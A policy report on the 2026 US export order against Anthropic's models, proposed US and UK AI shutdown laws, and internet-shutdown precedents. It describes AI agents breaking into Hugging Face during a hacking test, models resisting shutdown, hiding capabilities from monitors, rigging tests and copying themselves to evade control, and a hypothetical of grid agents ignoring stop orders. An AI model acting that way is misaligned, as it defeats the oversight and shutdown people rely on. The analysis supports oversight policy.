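Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework, meaning one that holds up at first sight. He thought the case was easiest to make for the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. However, a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers. The model's answers might also qualify as technology, since the regulations define the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack.

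Rozenshtein found a ban on all foreign access harder to defend. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so that only a complete ban would work. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak. Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer the order's terms from Anthropic's description.

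*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written after the text became public, was more sceptical. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or source code.

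The government could answer that a model's replies reveal more than they seem to, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, which is called distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. With enough work, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules still do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, giving someone access to a model's replies should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

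The essay also argues that Rozenshtein's suggestion about answers does not justify this order. The letter named the two models and required a licence for them, but did not identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone make.

The department's earlier opinions support the sceptics. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that Congress thought new authority was necessary, though the government could say it would only confirm an existing power. The order therefore seems easiest to defend for employees who handled the weights and hardest for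 ordinary customers, who were most of the people it affected.

### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Some observers suspected that the June order continued an older fight. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* recounts Anthropic's version of that history from a court filing. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

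The disagreement became public in February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent notices designating the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon worried that a private supplier could decide what the military's software could do. In June, a week before the Fable order, the White House made this concern general policy in a national security memorandum. It directed agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that personnel depended on. But Anthropic's two remaining restrictions covered uses that could be especially dangerous in a domestic emergency. A supplier's refusal is one of the few checks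 that work before an abuse happens, though voters have no control over the supplier.

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation for violating the company's freedom of speech. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

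On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the statute concerned a supplier's actions regardless of its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was written to address.

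On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

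None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. A different department issued it, and the models' capabilities provided a separate reason for it. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made it easier to tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment.

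### Who decided, on what standard, for how long and with what review?

Lutnick signed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, so those applications face more scrutiny than the decision to require a licence.

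The government applied a standard of "unacceptable risk" of diversion but published no test for what made a risk unacceptable. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the decision, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

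At the July hearing, Kessler said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The centre could still have worried about a particular gap, but its reported view makes it more important to know what evaluation Lutnick relied on.

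The order had no expiry date. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* notes that it would remain in force until the bureau sent another letter changing or cancelling it. Because a letter was enough, Lutnick could lift the controls as quickly as he had imposed them, which helped Anthropic once the government wanted a settlement. If he had not wanted one, no deadline would have forced him to reconsider. A declared emergency would at least have been public, but its one-year limit would have been little help to a company whose product was unavailable for less than three weeks.

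Nobody outside the executive reviewed the order before it ended. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the company dropped the case after access returned. The suit therefore did not settle whether access is an export. The July hearing also came after the government lifted the controls.

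Anthropic complained that the June order did not follow a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, but it did not object to the government having such a power. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

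### The voluntary review scheme and GPT-5.6

The government had already begun to set up such a process. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access. The agencies had until August to set up the scheme, so it was not ready when Amazon's report reached the government.

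OpenAI soon went through an improvised version of it. On 26 June the company said it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company did not consider the government's reviews sustainable. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI restricted its model before the public relied on it, which avoided the disruption of a sudden shutdown. But courts and legislatures have even less to review after an informal request than after a letter.

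At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme. Taking part was still legally voluntary, but a company that declined had reason to expect a letter like Anthropic's. Rozenshtein had argued in June that if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should first write standards and a defined process into law. The shutdown bills of July 2026 were attempts to do that.

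## What would the proposed AI shutdown laws allow, and how are they limited?

On 23 July 2026, about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the government an explicit power to shut down AI systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. In Britain, a backbench MP had already proposed a similar power in an amendment to a cyber security bill. All three proposals would let a minister act without waiting for a legislature or a court. The proposals differ on whether harm must already have happened, how long an order lasts, and when a judge can review it.

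### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian computer networks. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

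The bill would apply to a company that gives other people access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power at cloud market prices. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. The bill would not cover a laboratory with no customers, however capable its models are. But the Secretary could order a covered company to stop even a model that it uses only in-house. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down.

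The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and can issue an order only after deciding that one of these incidents has occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
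- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition of loss of control is very broad because it has no minimum level of harm. The bill's examples are serious, such as a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, but the definition is not limited to them. A coding assistant that rigs a programmer's tests to pass has arguably pursued an unintended goal too. The main protection against an absurd order is the requirement that any action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

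The bill does not count events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This exclusion might cover the incident that prompted the bill, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Because the bill does not define "structured testing", the government could argue that agents loose on the internet are no longer in a test, and the company could answer that a badly contained test still qualifies.

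The bill encourages measures short of a full shutdown. When writing the rules for companies, the Secretary must consider slowing a model's answers, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an older version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary only has to consider these things, so most of the gentler measures might never become requirements.

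A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users if it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then checks compliance by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and nothing in the bill prevents that court from suspending the order while it decides the case.

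Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. However, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception could excuse a company whose off switch failed during a crisis, if it repaired the switch in that time.

The bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the Secretary to renew it, or to withdraw it once the danger has passed. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the action ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

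### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a U.S. House bill from a group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of it concerns routine oversight, such as audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It applies to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even one with no customers.

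A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
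- evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk counts as imminent if it is "present or impending", so the Secretary can act before a disaster. This matters most in cases such as a model that can help a terrorist make a pathogen. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government might have to wait until people had died, and by then the terrorist would no longer need the model.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another one over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times,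 for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic set no such conditions. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, but the duty to publish covers only final orders, so the public might not learn the terms of a provisional one.

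The developer can ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, though they can hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A federal district court in Washington can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully violates one could also face a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalties.

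An order can apply to particular people, uses or means of access. The Secretary could therefore block one dangerous feature and leave the rest of a model running. The Secretary could also suspend a model for everyone except those on an approved list, like the one Lutnick drew up for Mythos 5, or for everyone except the government. That would come close to a takeover, even though neither American bill lets the government seize the weights.

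### Would the FRONTIER Act have stopped the June order?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An action that bypassed it would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A later law could create another route only by referring expressly to section 8. The Kill Switch Act has no such reference, so if Congress passed both bills as written, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not use that act to deal with an imminent catastrophe.

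This clause seems to address the Anthropic episode, but whether it applies depends on the government's reason for acting. An official who cited the risk of foreign military intelligence obtaining a model, as Lutnick did, could claim to be enforcing export controls, which section 8 leaves in place. Anthropic could respond that the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, and the clause covers actions taken even "in substantial part" on that ground. A court would then have to determine the government's motive.

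The bill would also weaken Anthropic's argument that rival models could produce the same exploit, because it excludes publicly accessible information only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model like Anthropic's own. Anthropic might still argue that help any rival model will give is not the non-public assistance the definition requires. The Secretary would have to answer that argument in a written finding, which Lutnick never had to produce.

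### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed his amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with help from the campaign group ControlAI. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other MPs in support, from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. The amendment would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them. The power would not exist until ministers made those regulations.

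To use the power, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI system need not have acted on its own, so the power would also cover an attack by people using AI. The system must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services.

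Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the government, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to stop it happening again. Breaching these duties would be a criminal offence. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed an operator was committing the offence, or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn the systems off themselves.

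An operator subjected to this direct action could go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The amendment does not expressly extend this right to the original shutdown direction, so an operator who obeyed that direction would probably have to challenge it through ordinary judicial review.

The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House, but there would be no vote and no end date. The power would be narrower than the one in the Civil Contingencies Act, but it would lack that act's seven-day deadline for Parliament's approval.

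### Where the proposals stand

Neither American bill had got past committee by early autumn. PolicyRisk (2026) lists at least 11 cosponsors from both parties for the Kill Switch Act by 5 October, but no votes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bills have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

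The House of Commons passed the British bill on 16 June without Sobel's amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes that day on three other amendments but not on his. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

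Ministers did want more authority over AI companies. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that a new government clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection might reveal a danger earlier, but it is a different power from emergency shutdown.

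| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (US) | Sobel amendment (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of State |
| Who receives it | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from a costly AI system | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Data centres, including those running AI systems |
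| Trigger | An incident that has happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A network failure linked to AI that poses a catastrophic risk |
| What it can stop | Access to a model, or the model itself | Training, deployment or internal use | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| Duration | No stated end | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No stated end |
| Review | Request to the Secretary; federal appeals court | Department hearing; courts mostly after a final order | High Court for direct enforcement; report to Parliament |
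| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Criminal offence; penalty not specified |
| Latest recorded stage | No vote by 5 October 2026 | In committee | Not adopted by the Commons; government opposed a similar Lords proposal |

### One incident under each law

Suppose a large American company's model helps run electricity networks in the United States and Britain. One Monday, agents based on it ignore instructions to stop, change the settings on several networks and copy themselves onto rented servers. Nobody has been hurt and the damage is small, but engineers fear a long blackout. The company thinks it can regain control within two days.

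Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act on Monday, because the agents' disobedience already counts as a loss-of-control scenario. The Secretary might cut off only the electricity companies' accounts, or order a full shutdown. The company would have until Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have until the following Monday to reply. If the company regained control on Wednesday as expected, the order could still continue, because the incident would still have "occurred". The company's best argument would be that continuing the shutdown was no longer proportionate.

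The Secretary of Commerce would have a harder decision under the FRONTIER Act. The agents have evaded control, but the Secretary must also judge that they could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. A long winter blackout could plausibly cause that much harm. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on Monday and the company asked for a hearing on Tuesday, the decision would be due within 30 days. The provisional order would lapse a week after that unless a final order replaced it. If the company regained control and removed the danger on Wednesday, the Secretary would have to lift the order without waiting for the hearing.

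The British minister could shut down a data centre in Britain that was running the agents, even if the agents had only rented space there. This is an advantage over the American bills, which mainly bind the developer and would not empower the developer to switch off copies on other people's machines. But a British order would not stop the model from running in a data centre in Virginia. It might also disconnect unrelated customers in the same building, and the data centre could not reopen until its operator had taken the required steps.

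### Is a mandatory kill switch a good idea?

Supporters argue that a government should work out who can stop a dangerous system before it starts causing harm. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu as arguing that the government needs "clear authority and process". Moran added that AI was going to keep advancing, "and it should". In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel compares the harm an uncontrolled superintelligent AI could cause with that of a nuclear strike, and calls the gap between such threats and Britain's preparations "untenable".

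The practical case for requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability doesn't depend on superintelligence. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, but a company whose agents have spread across its customers' systems might find it much harder. A legal duty would make companies solve that problem in advance. The Kill Switch Act and Sobel's amendment both include this duty. The FRONTIER Act does not, so the Secretary could issue a well-drafted order that a company was unable to carry out.

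*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Each proposal names an official, but the two American bills name different ones, so a company might receive conflicting instructions if both became law. The objection about when a shutdown would be justified is stronger, especially for the Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control. Limiting that definition to cases with a credible risk of serious harm would fix much of the problem without making the government wait for people to die.

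A president could also use a kill switch to punish a company or deny critics a useful tool. Supporters can reply that the government already has ways to do this, as Anthropic's experience shows, and that a statute would at least require a stated reason. That is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would block some of those other ways, but it is less persuasive for the Kill Switch Act, which would add a power without restricting any existing ones.

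A switch could also make people feel safer than they are. A company might pass every drill and still fail to stop a model that had hidden copies of itself, and officials might permit riskier uses because they believed they could always turn the system off. Regular exercises and audits would help, but officials would learn little from a drill with a cooperative model about whether the switch would stop an uncooperative one. I think this is a reason to test the switch under hostile conditions rather than do without one.

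Attackers might target the shutdown switch itself. Anyone who could trigger it, or forge a government order, could disable every service that relied on the model. The added risk depends on the design. Companies can already cut off models that they host, so sending a legal order to staff who verify it adds little risk. A switch that a government office could operate remotely would be much more dangerous. Neither American bill requires one. Sobel's amendment at least requires secure communications with data centres.

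None of the proposals deals well with models whose weights anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act could stop a developer from releasing the weights, but an order issued after release would not bind people who already had copies. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer access to a model and earn a lot from it, so it would not cover a hobbyist or a foreign gang running one privately. A British minister could close a domestic data centre that was running a downloaded model if the other conditions were met, but copies abroad would keep working. A kill switch is useful if the most dangerous models stay on a few companies' servers, but it loses much of its value if models of similar ability become freely available.

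The British government rejected the Lords proposal, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That is true, but cutting off a model that was damaging British hospitals could still help them. The government's reply did not really address Clement-Jones's narrower claim that ministers lacked a clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the view that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. With a working alternative, a minister could shut down a dangerous system without shutting down the services that used it.

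### The voluntary alternative

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

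The accord could still prevent some emergencies if auditors find problems early and companies act on them. It creates no new shutdown power that a president could abuse, but it also gives the government no way to compel a company that refuses to act. It leaves the government's existing powers unchanged, so signing it does not legally protect a company from another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

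## What do internet shutdowns teach about a power to switch off AI?

Governments have ordered AI models offline only a few times, but they cut off the internet often enough for us to see how they use such a power in practice. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now, gives totals that add up to 906 internet shutdowns between 2023 and 2025. Many of these happened in countries with written rules, time limits and courts.

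### How a government turns off the internet

Most governments cannot shut down the internet themselves, so an official orders the companies they license to run telephone and internet networks to do it. In India, for example, each operator must appoint a "nodal officer" in every service area to receive these orders from a police officer of at least superintendent rank. The operator's engineers can then turn off mobile data at particular towers, slow it until it is useless, or block certain apps. They can also withdraw the routing announcements that tell other networks how to reach the operator's customers. An operator that refuses risks losing its licence.

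A shutdown order works faster and more completely when fewer companies have to carry it out. Egypt had only a handful of large internet providers in January 2011, and most of the country's connections disappeared within about half an hour. In 2012 the network monitoring firm Renesys classified countries by how many of their companies connected directly to foreign networks. It rated countries with one or two such companies as at severe risk of disconnection, those with fewer than ten as at significant risk, and those with more than forty, including the United States, as resistant.

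Frontier AI looks more like Egypt's internet. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, run the leading American models, and customers reach them directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In June 2026, one letter to one company was enough to take two models offline worldwide. A government might need fewer than ten letters to switch off every leading American model. That is helpful in a real emergency, but it also means few people are in a position to refuse an improper order.

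Shutting down the internet or AI in one country can affect others. When Cameroon's internet failed during protests in October 2025, the neighbouring Central African Republic lost service too, because it depends on undersea cables that land in Cameroon. Countries that rely on American AI models are in a similar position, and they have no say in an American order to switch those models off.

### American law: an old power and a failed bill

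Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in American law to a power over the whole internet. The president can close radio stations, or hand them to a government department, after proclaiming a national emergency or a "state of public peril or disaster". This probably covers mobile phone networks, since they use radio. He can close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States, and that power ends no later than six months after the war or threat ends. The government must compensate owners whose equipment it uses.

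A data centre sends its answers out mainly over fibre-optic cable, so a president who wanted to use section 706 against an AI model would probably need at least a threat of war. He would also have to argue that the data centre is a facility for wire communication. The act's definition includes services incidental to transmitting a message, which might cover the equipment that delivers a model's reply but is harder to apply to the chips that compose it. No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, so no court has had to decide how far it reaches.

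In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a bill that would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" and order the operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. The measures would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them, and a later version required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. Critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". Lieberman made that label harder to rebut by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that America needed the same ability.

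The bill's supporters replied that section 706 already gave the president a cruder power with fewer limits. They had a point, but the bill would have left section 706 in place, so a president could still have used it. In February 2011, just after Egypt's shutdown, the senators introduced a new version with a clause saying that no official had authority to "shut down the Internet". The critics stopped both versions before a vote in the full Senate, and section 706, which lacks the bill's deadlines, is still law.

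### SOP 303, the procedure that nobody may read

The United States also has a procedure for cutting off mobile phone service, Standard Operating Procedure 303. Federal officials and the phone companies agreed on it in 2006. The year before, the authorities had cut service in New York's road tunnels after the July bombings in London. The main fear was that someone could set off a bomb by phone. Under SOP 303, senior state or federal homeland security officials can request a shutdown. A federal coordination centre asks them a set of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then passes the request to the carriers. The centre also handles restoring service.

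The public does not know what the questions are. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, requested SOP 303 in 2012, partly because in August 2011 San Francisco's BART rail system had turned off mobile service in some of its stations for about three hours to hinder a protest. (BART controlled the underground equipment and did not need SOP 303.) The Department of Homeland Security released a version with almost everything blacked out.

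A federal judge ordered the department to disclose the procedure in 2013, but the appeals court in Washington reversed him in February 2015. It accepted that publication could endanger lives, because an attacker who knew how officials verified a request might be able to block a shutdown or fake a request for one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

The appeals court's concern is serious and applies equally to AI shutdown orders. Nobody should publish the passwords that staff use to check an order. But a government could say who can order a shutdown, what they have to establish, and when service must return, without helping an attacker. California took a more open approach after the BART incident. Since 2013 its law has generally required a government body to get a judge's approval before cutting off communications. In an extreme emergency officials can act first, but they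 must normally apply to the judge within six hours.

### India's rules and the Supreme Court

India has the most developed law on internet shutdowns, and for years it also had the most shutdowns. Officials relied on general powers, including an 1885 telegraph law, until the Department of Telecommunications issued the first specific rules, the *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*. Under these rules, only the top civil servant in the national or state home department could order a shutdown, except in urgent cases, and a committee had to review each order. The rules did not originally limit how long an order could last.

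In August 2019 the national government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir just before it removed the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court, which ruled in January 2020 that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. A government therefore has to show that a suspension is necessary and proportionate, and it cannot suspend service indefinitely. It must also publish its orders so that the people affected can challenge them, and the review committee has to look at a continuing suspension every week.

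India's Supreme Court ruled against indefinite internet shutdowns, but it left the restrictions in Kashmir in place and told the government to review its own orders. In May 2020, when Kashmiris still had no 4G mobile data, the court asked a special committee to assess whether the restrictions were needed. The committee consisted of two senior national officials and the region's own chief secretary, according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panels orders on JK internet curbs* (2024). Kashmir went without 4G for 550 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*, and service returned in February 2021, more than a year after the ruling.

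India replaced the 2017 rules with the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, which include much of what the court had asked for. An official must publish each order, give reasons, define the area and the type of service, and set a duration of no more than 15 days, a limit that dates from a 2020 amendment. Before issuing an order, the official must consider whether any other reasonable means would work. In urgent cases a slightly less senior official can sign, but the order lapses unless a superior confirms it within 24 hours.

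The review committee must meet within five days of an order and can set it aside. In a state, its members are the chief secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary. The rules exclude the home secretary, who issues the orders, but all three reviewers are serving officials of the same government. Many shutdowns also last less than five days, so the committee may meet after the internet has come back.

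The rules have other gaps. They do not say where or how quickly an official must publish an order. They do not prevent the official from issuing a new 15-day order when the old one expires, or expressly require the committee to review an order again. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* noted that the draft rules also did not require the committee to publish its findings, which may conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling.

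### Have Indian officials complied?

*Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) cites evidence that 18 of India's 28 states shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of them did not publish their orders. Citizens can file a freedom of information request, but officials have up to 30 days to answer and can refuse on security grounds. Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* found that officials in six states were ignoring the Supreme Court's ruling or using legal technicalities to get around it.

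Where officials do write orders, the reasoning is often thin. *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024*, an analysis by the Indian digital rights organisation SFLC.in, found that orders from Jammu and Kashmir in early 2025 had become more precise, citing the correct rule and naming individual phone towers. But they still used the same stock justifications, such as "anti-national elements". In Manipur, where ethnic violence broke out in May 2023, officials renewed the shutdown every five days for a prolonged period and copied the justification from one order to the next. SFLC.in noted that orders in Assam cited a law that was no longer in force and gave no end time. The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, found that an order from Bihar in March 2023 blocked several apps that were no longer available in India, including Google+, so the official who signed it had probably not read the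 list.

The Supreme Court has enforced its ruling inconsistently. In early 2024 it told the government to publish the review committee's orders for Jammu and Kashmir, after hearing that the government still wasn't doing so. But it dismissed another petition asking it to enforce the 2020 guidelines, according to Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns*.

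Publishing shutdown orders does seem to make a difference when it happens. In 2022 the state of West Bengal cut off the internet to stop cheating in school exams, and it released its order and the committee's findings only after somebody sued. Once the High Court in Calcutta could read them, it suspended the shutdown as disproportionate, though the committee had seen the same order without stopping the shutdown.

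India had 65 recorded shutdowns in 2025, the fewest since 2017. The ruling and the new rules may have had a delayed effect, or it may have been a quieter year, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

### What the worldwide counts show

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95, more than any other country. Armed conflict accounted for 125 shutdowns, and protests or political instability for 64. Another 12 came around elections and 11 during school exams. The number of countries affected each year has grown from 28 in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025*.

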